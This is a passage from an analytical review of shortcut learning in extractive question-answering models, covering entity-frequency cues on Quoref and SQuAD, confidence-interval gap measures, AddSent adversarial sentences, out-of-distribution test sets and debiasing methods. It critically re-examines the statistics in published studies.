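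These points greatly weaken the original argument. The filter may well have hurt the readers designed to add up mentions, but these scores can't establish that, particularly since the Stanford Reader seems to add them up too.

### Main entities in Quoref

The most relevant results for later models come from Quoref. Dasigi and colleagues checked whether the answer to each development question was the paragraph's main entity, which they defined as the first or the most frequent one. They did this for BERT and XLNet, a similar language model pretrained on more text. The answer was the main entity for 48% of the questions XLNet answered correctly and 11% of those it got wrong.

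These percentages are shares of the questions XLNet got right or wrong, not accuracies. Its accuracy on main-entity questions can be calculated by combining them with its overall exact match, 64.5%. Out of every 100 questions, XLNet answered 64.5 correctly, and the main entity was the correct answer to 48% of these, or 31.0. Of the 35.5 it got wrong, the main entity was the correct answer to 11%, or 3.9. Its accuracy on main-entity questions was therefore 31.0 / (31.0 + 3.9), or about 89%.

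| Model | Main entity, among correct (%) | Main entity, among wrong (%) | Implied accuracy, main entity (%) | Implied accuracy, other answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 51 | 12 | 86 | 44 |
| XLNet | 48 | 11 | 89 | 52 |

Both models' figures imply that the main entity is the answer to about 35% of the questions, as expected if both sets of figures describe the same dataset.

The gap for XLNet is 37 points, and Dasigi and colleagues conclude on their poster that the model exploits the tendency of answers to be main entities. Part of the gap arises because these models can return only one span, while about 9% of the development questions have an answer made up of several separate spans, such as a list of cities. If all such questions are in the "other answers" group, XLNet's accuracy on the rest of that group is about 60%, and the gap shrinks to 29 points.

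Questions about main entities may also be easier, but difficulty for humans probably does not explain all of XLNet's gap. People got 86.75% exact match on a sample of Quoref's test questions. If 35% of those questions were also about main entities and people answered all of them correctly, they would have got about 80% of the others right. The human gap would therefore be at most about 20 points, which is smaller than XLNet's. Still, some questions, such as those that require linking a pronoun to a minor character, may be much harder for a model than for a person without any shortcut being involved.

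The analysis also cannot separate frequency from position, since an entity counts as "main" if it is either first or most frequent. BERT trained without questions, which nearly always names the most frequent entity, got 19.8% exact match on the development set. That is well short of 35%, which suggests that many answers are in the main-entity group only because they come first. (Some of the difference may come from BERT choosing a different form of the right name.)

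The best evidence of a preference would be in the model's wrong answers. For about 760 of the 2,418 development questions, the correct answer was not the main entity and XLNet answered incorrectly. If XLNet favours main entities, it should have chosen the main entity in many of these cases, and more often than a model that erred for other reasons would. The published analysis reports only how often the correct answer was the main entity, not how often XLNet's wrong answer was.

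Wu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. A model trained without questions solved 21.5% of Quoref's development questions, which they say can indicate a tendency to select the most frequent named entity. On the 200 questions their annotator wrote about Quoref paragraphs, the figure was 11.6%, and leading models scored 13 to 18 points lower than on Quoref itself. The ten-point fall in the share of questions solvable this way can explain at most about ten points of that drop, so the rest must have other causes. The new questions may be harder because the annotator had to connect expressions in different sentences and worked with paragraphs chosen for their many names and pronouns.

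### Models that pick a single span

Adding up an entity's scores over all its mentions was popular for a few years. *Embracing data abundance* (2016) lists six papers that had already adopted the method, and *CliCR* (2018) used one such model, the Gated-Attention Reader, on clinical case reports. Pretrained models such as BERT have since largely replaced these readers.

Span-picking models usually choose one place in the passage. *Learning Recurrent Span Representations for Extractive Question Answering* (2016) describes an early model that scores every candidate span separately and returns the one with the highest score. BERT-style models do the same, using the product of the start and end probabilities as the score. With the numbers from the earlier example, such a model would answer Cho, because it scores the six mentions of Lopez separately and 0.30 is higher than 0.07.

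A model may also sum probabilities over mentions when the passage is a long document. Datasets of long documents often give the answer's text without marking which mentions support it. Cheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Assumptions Matter*, give an example in which a document mentions "Joan Rivers" three times, but only two of the mentions support the answer. They score an answer either by adding the probabilities of all spans with the same text or by taking the highest one. Only adding gives frequent names the advantage they have in the Attention Sum Reader. They recommend the method that matches how the model was trained, a choice based on accuracy rather than on avoiding the shortcut.

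A model can learn the shortcut even when it answers with the highest-scoring span. BERT trained without questions does not add up scores across an entity's mentions, yet it followed the rule. It must have learned to give higher scores to mentions of entities that occur often, or to mentions that share some other feature, such as being the subject of the opening sentence.

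## Comparing questions a shortcut can and cannot answer

If a model relies on a shortcut, it should score higher on questions the shortcut can answer than on the rest. Kadlec and colleagues used this idea when they plotted accuracy against the frequency of the answer. Mikula and colleagues turned it into a procedure that works for any feature a program can compute, and applied it to SQuAD. The procedure requires only the model's answers to an existing test set.

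### How the split works

1. Choose a feature that might guide the model and compute its value for every test question. For answer length, the value is the number of words in the gold answer.
2. Choose a threshold and split the test set into questions with values up to the threshold and questions with higher values.
3. Draw 800 questions at random from the first part and compute the model's exact match on them. Do this 100 times, then do the same for the second part.
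4. For each part, drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the 100 scores. The remaining scores run from a lower end L to an upper end U, which gives a 95% confidence interval.
5. Report the distance between the nearer ends of the two intervals, or zero if they overlap:

gap = max(0, L₁ − U₂, L₂ − U₁).

Suppose a model correctly answers 76% of the first part and 84% of the second. With 800 questions per round, the first interval runs from about 73.0 to 79.0 and the second from about 81.5 to 86.5. The gap between the intervals is 81.5 − 79.0 = 2.5 points, while the difference between the two scores is 8 points.

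The gap is therefore a conservative measure. For models that score between 80% and 90%, it is about five points smaller than the plain difference, so it can be zero even when the plain difference is as much as about five points. Mikula and colleagues multiply 0.975 by 0.975 to get a 95% chance that the true difference is at least as large as the gap. The real chance is higher, because one interval can miss slightly without making the conclusion false. But this assumes that the threshold was chosen without looking at the results, and they used the results to choose it.

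### Seven features on SQuAD

Mikula and colleagues took five features from earlier research and added two of their own: the number of entities of the type asked for and the answer's position relative to the question's subject. The table gives the threshold for each feature and how many of the 10,570 questions in SQuAD's validation set fall in the part where BERT did worse.

| Feature | Value computed for each question | Threshold | Questions in worse part |
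|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Words in the answer | 4 | 3,124 |
| Distance to question words | Words between the answer and the nearest word from the question | 7 | 1,651 |
| Question–answer similarity | Shared vocabulary of question and answer, with rare words counting more | 0.1 | 954 |
| Entities of the type asked for | Number of such entities in the passage | 0 | 5,006 |
| Shared words | Number of different words that occur in both question and passage | 3 | 3,281 |
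| Position relative to subject | Whether the answer comes before the question's subject, after it, or after several mentions of it | 1 | 1,672 |
| Answer position | Which sentence contains the answer | not given | not given |

They tested seven models. They fine-tuned BERT, two sizes of RoBERTa, and ELECTRA on SQuAD to pick an answer span. They also fine-tuned T5 on SQuAD, but it writes out its answer. T0 and Flan-T5 write their answers too, but they had already learned to follow instructions on many tasks and got no further training. Those tasks included SQuAD for Flan-T5 but not for T0. The last column gives the same measure for people. The table leaves out answer position, for which neither the models nor people had any gap, but the averages include it.

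| Gap in points | BERT | RoBERTa-Base | ELECTRA | T5 | RoBERTa-Large | T0 | Flan-T5 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 12.5 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Distance to question words | 8.6 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Question–answer similarity | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Entities of the type asked for | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
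| Shared words | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Position relative to subject | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Distance to question words is the clearest sign of a shortcut, with a gap of 8.6 points for BERT and almost none for people. Answer length has the largest gaps, but the gap is just as large for people. Mikula and colleagues think this is because it is harder to decide exactly where a long answer should begin and end.

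The gaps are smaller for entities of the type the question asks for. The gaps for BERT, RoBERTa-Base and ELECTRA are about two points larger than the human gap, RoBERTa-Large's is close to it, and Flan-T5 has none. T0 has the largest gap although it never trained on SQuAD, so it can't have learned a shortcut from that dataset. It may have learned one from its other tasks. It may also lose points on exact match because it generates free-form text, which can be worded differently from the reference answers.

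RoBERTa-Base has a slightly larger gap on this feature than BERT, although it was pretrained on more text. Mikula and colleagues speculate that more data might make a model more likely to just look for an entity of the right type. However, they trained each model only once, and with 100 rounds of resampling the gap can shift by about half a point from one run to the next.

Later results also go against this idea. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure but expressed the gap as a percentage of accuracy. For an entity feature, the gap was 3.7% for BERT, and 2.6% and 1.1% for two RoBERTa-Base models with different training settings. This time RoBERTa-Base had a smaller gap than BERT, and the two RoBERTa-Base models differed more from each other than the worse one did from BERT.

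### Counting candidates and counting mentions

None of the seven features counts how often the passage mentions the answer. The one with the most similar name, entities of the type asked for, counts the candidate answers. If the question starts with "Who", for example, it counts the personal names in the passage. Mikula and colleagues suspected that several such names might confuse a model that only looked for a name of the right type.

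The entity-frequency rule can succeed on a passage with many candidates and fail on one with few, because it depends on mention counts. For example, the rule gets the question right when a passage names ten people, the correct one five times and the other nine once each. It fails when a passage names only two people but mentions the wrong one more often.

The threshold makes the feature even less relevant to this question. A threshold of 0 separates passages with no entity of the right type from passages with at least one, so passages with one matching name and passages with ten are in the same part. Questions that do not ask for an entity, such as "Why did the board replace her?", presumably count as zero. If so, the two parts contain different kinds of question, and some kinds may be easier to answer exactly. Mikula and colleagues also do not say on which part the models did worse.

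Štefánik and colleagues describe their entity feature differently, as a model's reliance on the answer containing the first entity of the type the question asks for. This feature combines type with position and does not depend on how often the passage mentions the entity.

The number of candidate answers and the prominence of the right one both seem to matter, though the evidence is informal. In *longhorns at DADC 2022*, Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) describe a competition in which they wrote questions to fool an extractive model, which got 62% of them wrong. They often worded a question to point towards a wrong answer. In their experience, this worked best when the right answer was not the most salient entity of its type and the passage had many other entities of that type.

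They also gave the model a passage about the Texas coloniser Stephen Austin and asked who had won a Golden Globe for best actor in 1997. The model confidently answered Stephen Austin. But they use "salient" to mean either central to the topic or mentioned first, so these observations do not isolate the effect of mention counts. They also did not report separate error rates for the two conditions.

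A feature for the entity-frequency shortcut would be easy to define. Let n(e) be the number of times the passage names entity e, with variants of a name merged and pronouns left out, and let a be the gold answer. The answer's frequency rank is

r = 1 + the number of entities e with n(e) > n(a).

A threshold of 1 then separates questions whose answer is the most frequent entity from anti-shortcut examples, where another entity is more frequent than the answer. In the passage about the clinic, Lopez has three mentions by this count and Cho has one, so "Who founded the clinic?" has rank 1 and "Who headed the clinic after 2003?" has rank 2. Questions with a tie for first place should be left out because the rule gives no single answer.

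This split would also make the difference in accuracy easy to interpret. Suppose a model follows the rule on a share s of all questions, reads properly on the others, and gets a share q of those right. Its accuracy is s + (1 − s)q where the rule works and (1 − s)q where it fails, so the difference is s, whatever q is. If the two parts were equally hard to read, a plain difference of 8 points would mean that the model used the shortcut on 8% of questions.

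The questions a shortcut can answer and those it cannot may well differ in difficulty, so it would help to split them further. Comparing only passages that name exactly two people would keep the number of candidates fixed. Separating answers that come first in the passage from those that don't would help distinguish the effect of frequency from that of position. The Quoref analysis of main entities combined the two.

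SQuAD is barely large enough for this comparison. About a third of its answers are proper names, which would leave roughly 3,400 validation questions. Mikula and colleagues normally required at least 1,600 questions in each part, so the split would have to be nearly even. CNN/Daily Mail would be a better choice because every answer in it is an entity.

### An earlier split into easy and hard questions

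Sugawara and colleagues had already split the questions in 12 datasets in 2018, using two shortcuts. They gave a trained model only the first two words of each question, such as "When did", and checked whether the answer was in the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question. A question was "hard" if the model scored zero and the answer was in some other sentence, and "easy" otherwise.

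The table shows results on four of the datasets for BiDAF, the neural reader they used for extractive questions. TriviaQA pairs quiz questions with Wikipedia articles. The scores for easy questions can be calculated from the other columns.

| Dataset | Hard questions (%) | Exact match, all (%) | Exact match, hard (%) | Exact match, easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 15.7 | 67.9 | 38.7 | 73 |
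| NewsQA | 30.0 | 40.2 | 27.9 | 45 |
| TriviaQA | 59.8 | 44.0 | 30.0 | 65 |
| WikiHop | 36.9 | 43.8 | 2.3 | 68 |

Sugawara and colleagues conclude that researchers may have overestimated these models. But the definition of "hard" exaggerates the difference. Any question that the model gets right from two words counts as easy, so the hard questions are partly selected because the model got them wrong.

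WikiHop is the most extreme case. BiDAF scored 42.6% with only two words of each question and 43.8% with the full question. It could answer almost none of the questions that remained after removing those it could answer from two words. The multiple-choice datasets have the same problem. On all five, the model used for multiple choice scored below random guessing on the hard questions. On one of them it scored 4.3%, where guessing would get 25%, and poor reading alone would not explain a score that far below chance.

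The sentence criterion does not use the model's answers, so it gives a fairer comparison. On SQuAD, BiDAF got 71.4% exact match when the answer was in the most similar sentence and 56.6% when it was not. This 15-point difference is smaller than the gap of about 35 points between easy and hard questions. On WikiHop, the score was slightly lower when the answer was in the most similar sentence (41.7%) than when it was not (43.9%).

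### Harder for the model or harder to read

Anti-shortcut examples may be harder to answer for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Sugawara and colleagues checked this by labelling 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset, without knowing which were which. For SQuAD, 13 of the 22 valid easy questions required only matching words, compared with 5 of the 23 valid hard ones. Five of the easy questions and 11 of the hard ones required background knowledge. Four of the 30 hard questions were ambiguous, compared with one of the 30 easy ones.

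These samples are small, but they suggest that the hard questions do require more knowledge. Sugawara and colleagues wanted to find out what makes questions difficult, so they took this as a sign that their split worked. It is a problem for detecting shortcuts, however, because a model that used no shortcut would also do worse on the hard questions.

Mikula and colleagues deal with this problem by measuring a human gap. SQuAD's validation questions have answers from three people, so one person's answers can serve as predictions and another's as gold answers. They used this method to compute the gap between the two parts and reported the smallest gap among the annotators. In their view, only the part of a model's gap above this level can count as reliance on a shortcut.

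Comparing the models' gaps with the human gap is a good idea, because without it answer length would look like the strongest shortcut. But reporting only the smallest human gap makes the models look worse by comparison. This hardly matters for distance to question words, where BERT's gap is so much larger than the human one. For entities of the type asked for, the model gap exceeds the human gap by only 1.8 points for BERT and 0.2 for RoBERTa-Large, and using the average human gap might remove much of that difference. As with Quoref, some questions may also be harder for models than for people even when no shortcut is involved.

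### When a smaller gap means little

A gap can also shrink because a model gets worse on the easier part. Mikula and colleagues warn about this, so they report the score on the harder part next to each gap. One training method intended to remove shortcuts reduced BERT's gap for entities of the type asked for from 2.5 to 0, but the score on the harder part also fell, from 78.6 to 75.6, so the score on the easier part must have fallen even more. T0's gap on this feature is more than twice as large as BERT's, but its score on the harder part is slightly higher, at 79.3.

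The gap also depends on general accuracy, because a model that makes few mistakes has less room for one. When the width of the intervals is added back, BERT gets roughly 24% of the harder part and 16% of the easier part wrong for this feature, compared with roughly 15% and 10% for RoBERTa-Large. Both models' error rates are about one and a half times as high on the harder part, although the gap falls from 2.5 for BERT to 0.9 for RoBERTa-Large.

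Mikula and colleagues conclude that more pretraining data and larger models reduce reliance on shortcuts. For this feature, the results are equally consistent with larger models making fewer mistakes of every kind. Expressing the gap as a percentage of accuracy, as Štefánik and colleagues do, doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because accuracy varies proportionally much less between models than the error rate does.

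### Does choosing the threshold inflate the gap?

For each feature, Mikula and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and kept the one that gave BERT the largest gap. They then reported the gap on the same validation questions they had used to choose the threshold. *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (Altman, 1998) describes the same kind of search in cancer studies, which tried every value of a tumour marker as the dividing line between two groups of patients and kept the one with the smallest p-value. When there is no real difference, such a search still finds a significant one about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

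A gap is much less likely to appear by chance here, because the measure is strict. Two 95% intervals of equal width fail to overlap by chance only about 0.6% of the time. Getting the usual 5% would require comparing 84% intervals, as *Contrasting Diversity Values* confirms in simulations. Drawing only 800 questions per round also makes the intervals wider than necessary when a part has thousands of questions. For entities of the type asked for, the plain difference has a standard error of about 0.8 points, but the gap stays at zero until that difference reaches about 5.5 points, or seven standard errors. Trying several thresholds would almost never produce a difference that large by chance.

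The threshold search can still exaggerate a real gap. For this feature it probably adds no more than about a point, but that is over half the amount by which BERT's gap exceeds the human gap. The other models' gaps should be less inflated, because Mikula and colleagues reused BERT's thresholds for them. Some inflation remains, since the models answer the same questions and probably share many mistakes.

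Another problem with the comparison with people is that the thresholds maximise BERT's gap, and people might have a larger gap at a different threshold. A fairer test would choose the threshold on half of the questions and measure the gaps of both models and people on the other half. *Comparison of multivariable methods for determining cutpoints of biomarkers* includes this kind of split among the methods it compares for medical data. This is much less of a problem for frequency rank, because the rule itself sets the threshold at 1.

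### From a gap to a cause

Even if the gap remains after all these checks, it does not show why the model does worse on one part. *Errudite* (Wu et al., 2019) argues that researchers should test a suspected cause explicitly, and presents an error-analysis tool that helps them do this by rewriting test items. *TACRED Revisited* (2020) applies this approach to a different task, identifying how two entities in a sentence are related. It first groups all sentences that contain another entity of the same type as one of the two, and checks whether the error rate in this group is above average. It then replaces or removes the extra entities and checks whether the wrong predictions change. For the entity-frequency shortcut, the corresponding experiment would be to change how often the passage names Lopez, without changing the facts, and check whether the model still answers Cho.

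## Adversarial passages and other datasets as tests

Researchers have long tested models by changing the passage. In 2017, Jia and Liang added a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. A model that matches words may take its answer from this sentence, which a careful reader should ignore. Researchers also commonly run a model on a second dataset, hoping that shortcuts learned from the first will fail there. Both tests have exposed weaknesses, but neither helps much in detecting reliance on entity frequency.

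### Adding a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang's main procedure, AddSent, starts from a SQuAD question such as "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", whose answer is Prague.

1. Change the question so that it is about something else, by replacing names and numbers with similar ones and other words with their opposites. Tesla becomes Tadakatsu, and 1880 becomes 1881.
2. Take a fake answer of the same type from a fixed list. Here it is Chicago.
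3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules.
4. Have online workers correct the grammar, and have other workers discard any sentence that is still ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer.

The resulting sentence, "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", goes at the end of the passage. The correct answer is still Prague. Each question can have up to five such sentences, and AddSent uses the one that produces the model's worst answer. AddOneSent, a milder version, uses one at random.

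| Passage | Average F1 of 16 models | F1 of people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| One random added sentence | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| Worst of up to five added sentences | 36.4 | 79.5 |

People also lose 13 points in the last row, but mostly because five attempts give them more chances to make a mistake. When people got a question wrong only after a sentence was added, they had taken the answer from that sentence 27.3% of the time. The four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely did so 96.6% of the time.

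The scores understate the effect. Majumder, Samant and Durrett (2021) report in *Model Agnostic Answer Reranking System for Adversarial Question Answering* that only 787 of the 1,000 sampled questions have an added sentence. Jia and Liang included the other 213 in the scores without changing them. If those 213 were of average difficulty, the 16 models scored only about 26 F1 on the 787 with an added sentence.

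### Why this tests word matching and not frequency

An AddSent sentence keeps much of the question's wording and contains a phrase of the right type, so it is likely to mislead a model that combines word matching with type matching. Results from one model, an ensemble of BiDAF readers, support this explanation. The ensemble was more likely to stay correct when the original passage also repeated the question's wording. The passage shared a four-word sequence with the question in 41.5% of the cases where the ensemble stayed correct, and in 21.0% of those where it failed. The ensemble also did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves little overlap between the question and the added sentence.

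Jia and Liang also added ten words of gibberish to passages. A search program chose the words to confuse a particular model, drawing on common words and the words of the question. Average F1 for four models fell to 6.7. When the program could use only common words, average F1 fell to 46.1, so some failures do not depend on the question's wording.

Mention counts barely matter in this test, because the fake answer is usually new to the passage and appears once. In one of Jia and Liang's examples, the question is about a quarterback who played in a Super Bowl at 38. The passage names Peyton Manning and John Elway once each, and the added sentence names Jeff Dean once. BiDAF switched from Elway, the right answer, to Dean, although counting names would not favor Dean.

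A model that always chose the most frequent name would usually give the same answer after AddSent adds a sentence. In the clinic passage, Lopez is still the most frequent name after a sentence about Jeff Dean is added, so the model would answer Lopez both times. Its score would barely change, and it would look more robust than any of the 16 models. The size of a model's drop on AddSent is therefore not evidence for or against the entity-frequency shortcut.

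Another shallow rule can pass much of the test. Majumder and colleagues took a model's ten highest-scoring answers and chose the one whose sentence shared the most words from names with the question. This works because AddSent usually changes a name. Jia and Liang found a changed name in 75 of the 100 failures they checked. The rule raised BERT's F1 from 40.9 to 61.2 on the adversarial examples but lowered it from 89.4 to 80.2 on the original ones. Majumder and colleagues conclude that a more complex defence that does well on this data may simply have learned such a rule.

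### Later models and later distractors

BERT scored 40.9, so pretraining alone did not solve the problem. Larger language models did much better on such sentences. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of OpenAI's models, reports that attacks using human-written adversarial items from the AdvSQuAD set succeeded 10.52% of the time against GPT-3.5 and never against GPT-4.

More elaborate distractors still lowered GPT-4's scores. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) describes a test whose questions require several facts and whose added paragraphs form a complete but irrelevant chain of reasoning. With two such paragraphs, GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9, and with four it fell from 91.1 to 77.0. The test used only 250 questions.

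*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that distractors in the context still mislead reasoning models, and proposes training on questions mixed with them. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical questions, for a model that answers from retrieved documents. Accuracy fell from 35.09% to 24.56% with adversarial passages and to 22.81% with conflicting ones. All three figures are multiples of 1/57, so the sample may have been only 57 questions, which would make the drops six and seven questions. Conflicting passages also differ from Jia and Liang's added sentences, which must not contradict the right answer.

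Ordinary edits to a passage lower a model's score much less than adversarial ones do. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced passages with later versions of the same Wikipedia paragraphs. Among 16 BERT-type models, the largest relative drop in F1 was 3.06%. AddSent, which was designed to test whether a model can tell a relevant sentence from a similar one, is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will fail on ordinary text.

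### Training on the added sentences

Jia and Liang also retrained BiDAF on SQuAD with AddSent-style sentences included, which raised its F1 on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean. On this version, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the original model scored 34.3. The retrained model had apparently learned new shortcuts, which were to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake names.

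Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) report much larger gains in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, a course project at the University of Texas at Austin. They tested two sizes of ELECTRA. The larger one got 85.46% exact match on SQuAD and 68.90% on AddSent. After training on a mixture of about 80% SQuAD and 20% AddSent questions, it got 89.97% and 88.43%. A further step trained it to score the right entity above others of the same type, which raised its AddSent score to 89.89%.

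These gains probably come partly from training on the test questions. The Hugging Face *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'* lists 3,560 AddSent items, all in a validation split. The project trained on 1,779 AddSent items, almost exactly half of that number. Since a question can appear with several added sentences, dividing the items at random would put versions of the same question in both halves. The project also lists 10,570 ordinary SQuAD questions in one training mixture, exactly the number in SQuAD's validation set. Unlike Jia and Liang, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh did not try a changed version of the attack.

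Their error analysis of the smaller model is also hard to use. They attribute 40.4% of its errors to negation and 29.9% to choosing the wrong entity of the right type. But they do not report how often negation occurs in the questions the model got right, so 40.4% could simply be how common negation is in the data. The totals are inconsistent too. The analysis covers 2,089 errors out of 3,560 items, which would mean 41% accuracy, but the project reports 54% for the same model elsewhere.

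Only the entity errors might involve frequency, but none of the project's categories records how often the passage mentions the wrong entity, so these errors could equally come from word matching or position.

### Testing on another dataset

Researchers can test for shortcuts without naming them in advance by using an out-of-distribution dataset, one collected differently from the training data. They assume that accidental cues differ between the datasets but that both require the same reading skill. If so, the score of a model that relied on cues in SQuAD should drop more on, say, news articles than the score of a model that reads.

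Scores fall sharply when a model is tested on datasets it was not trained on. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained BERT on SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that adds unanswerable questions. The model scored 75.6 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, but 48.7 on Natural Questions (real Google queries with Wikipedia passages), 46.7 on TriviaQA and 41.1 on NewsQA.

A fall can have many causes, though, including longer passages and different conventions about where an answer ends. Some cues also carry over from one dataset to another. Sen and Saffari found that more of their models answered a question correctly when it shared more words with the passage, even though most of the models had trained on other datasets. When a question with this overlap had no answer, more of the models wrongly gave one.

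They also tried a rule that returns the first entity of the type the question seems to ask for. It scored 30.0 F1 on SQuAD, 25.2 on TriviaQA and 35.9 on Natural Questions, but only 11.3 on NewsQA. These scores may include some credit for returning nothing on unanswerable questions. Still, a model that had learned this rule from SQuAD could do at least as well with it on Natural Questions.

### Do scores on other datasets reveal shortcuts?

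Štefánik and colleagues tested whether other datasets expose shortcuts. They took ten models trained on SQuAD, five of them popular downloads and five that they trained themselves, and ranked them by exact match on each of five other datasets. They also ranked the models by how little each relied on five shortcuts: word overlap, distance to question words, matching keywords, answer length and the first entity of the right type. They measured reliance as the relative drop in accuracy on SQuAD questions where the shortcut fails. If other datasets expose shortcuts, the two kinds of ranking should agree.

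They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time. A pair agrees if both rankings put the same model ahead. Without ties,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Ten models make 45 pairs, so 40 agreements and 5 disagreements would give (40 − 5)/45, or about 0.78.

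The table shows how well each dataset's ranking agrees with the rankings by average reliance and by reliance on the entity shortcut alone. SearchQA pairs quiz questions with search-engine results, and AdversarialQA has questions that people wrote to fool a model. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which RoBERTa-Large was trained on each dataset in turn.

| Dataset | τ, all five shortcuts | τ, entity shortcut | Average drop after training on it (%) |
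|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.42 | 15.28 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 0.38 | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.54 | 3.09 |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 0.49 | 3.17 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.27 | 16.21 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 0.20 | 3.22 |

The published paper gives two values for TriviaQA, 0.81 in one place and 0.87 in another. The ranks it prints support 0.81, since 40 pairs agree, 4 disagree and 1 is tied.

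Ranking models by their scores on Natural Questions is close to useless for this purpose, since 24 pairs agree and 20 disagree. SearchQA is little better. SQuAD's own validation questions work much better than either, although the point of testing on another dataset is to avoid using them. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting is the cause, because SearchQA passages contain markers between search results, while Natural Questions passages contain references. A model's score may then depend mostly on how well it handles the format.

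The differences among the other four datasets are too small to matter. For SQuAD, 37 pairs agree and 6 disagree, so TriviaQA's advantage comes from only a few pairs. With ten models, chance would produce a τ at least 0.25 from zero roughly a third of the time. Some of the agreement probably comes from general accuracy, which affects the gaps as well as the scores. ELECTRA-Base and BERT are the last two models in nearly every ranking with a high τ.

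The average reliance does not measure shortcuts alone either, because it includes answer length, where Mikula and colleagues found as large a gap for people as for models. This affects the paper's main warning, that choosing the best model by NewsQA or Natural Questions means choosing one that depends more on shortcuts. T5-Large does best on both datasets, but its average drop is 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-Large, the least reliant model. About three quarters of that difference comes from answer length. For distance to question words, the clearest shortcut of the five, T5-Large has the smallest drop of all ten models.

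### Shortcuts that datasets share

A good score on another dataset can be misleading, partly because the shortcuts are not peculiar to SQuAD (see the last column of the table). Štefánik and colleagues tested all six RoBERTa-Large models on SQuAD's validation questions. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA had drops about five times as large as the SQuAD model's, and the one trained on Natural Questions had about the same drop. Even the AdversarialQA and NewsQA models relied significantly on some of the shortcuts.

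Mikula and colleagues found much the same in their earlier study. Every gap that a model learned from SQuAD also appeared in a model trained on at least one other dataset, and training on TriviaQA enlarged all of these gaps. Only training on AdversarialQA reduced every gap that was above the human level, which suggests that asking people to write questions that fool a model removes some cues.

The very large drops may be only partly due to shortcuts. SQuAD questions are unfamiliar to a model trained on TriviaQA, and its accuracy may fall more on some kinds than on others. In Sen and Saffari's comparison, answers average two words in TriviaQA and three in SQuAD, so a TriviaQA model may cut long answers short. That would widen the gap for answer length even if the model read the passage correctly.

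TriviaQA also shows that a dataset can be bad for training and good for testing. It has the highest τ in the table and nearly the largest drop after training. Štefánik and colleagues found no clear relation between the two columns.

None of these studies measured whether the datasets share the entity-frequency shortcut, but rule baselines give some indication. Choosing the most-mentioned entity works far better than chance on both CNN and Daily Mail, so a model that learned to count mentions on one could still do well on the other by counting. WikiHop's full test set would be a better test, because the rule is no better than chance there. But WikiHop also requires combining several documents, so a low score would not show that counting was the cause.

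### When removing a shortcut does not help elsewhere

If shortcuts were what held models back on other datasets, a training method that reduced a shortcut should raise scores there. Mikula and colleagues tried three such methods on BERT, applying each to six features separately:

- Resampling repeats training questions from the smaller of the two parts, those that fit the shortcut and those that do not, until the parts are equal.
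- LearnedMixin trains the model together with a deliberately biased one, so that it gains little from questions the biased model already answers.
- Confidence regularisation trains the model to imitate a normally trained one, but with less confidence on questions that a biased model finds easy.

The table gives the average change in F1 across the six features.

| Method | AdversarialQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | All three |
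|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| LearnedMixin | −0.2 | −13.9 | −1.9 | −5.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.2 | +5.9 | +1.3 | +2.3 |

LearnedMixin reduced the targeted gaps most on average, but its performance also fell the most on other datasets. Resampling was the only method that reduced the gap for every feature, but it did not improve performance on other datasets. Confidence regularisation did best on other datasets but sometimes widened the gap it was meant to reduce. When Mikula and colleagues used it to reduce reliance on distance to question words, average F1 on the other datasets rose by 2.8 points, but the gap grew by 1.1 points. When they used it to reduce reliance on shared words, F1 rose by 1.5 points and the gap grew by 0.9.

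They take this as a sign that datasets share shortcuts, so a model can gain on a new dataset by relying on them more. That is possible, but training with confidence regularisation also took two to three times as many steps as usual, and the model learned from another model's probabilities instead of only from the marked answers. Either difference could improve scores even if shortcuts played no part. For distance to question words, they also used scores on other datasets to choose the method's settings, which may have inflated the gain. Each result comes from a single training run.

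Most of the gain is on Natural Questions, where scores had almost no relation to shortcut reliance in the later ranking study. A researcher who looked only at those scores would conclude that confidence regularisation had worked and LearnedMixin had failed, which is nearly the reverse of how the two methods affected shortcut reliance.

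## Training experiments that show when shortcuts are learned

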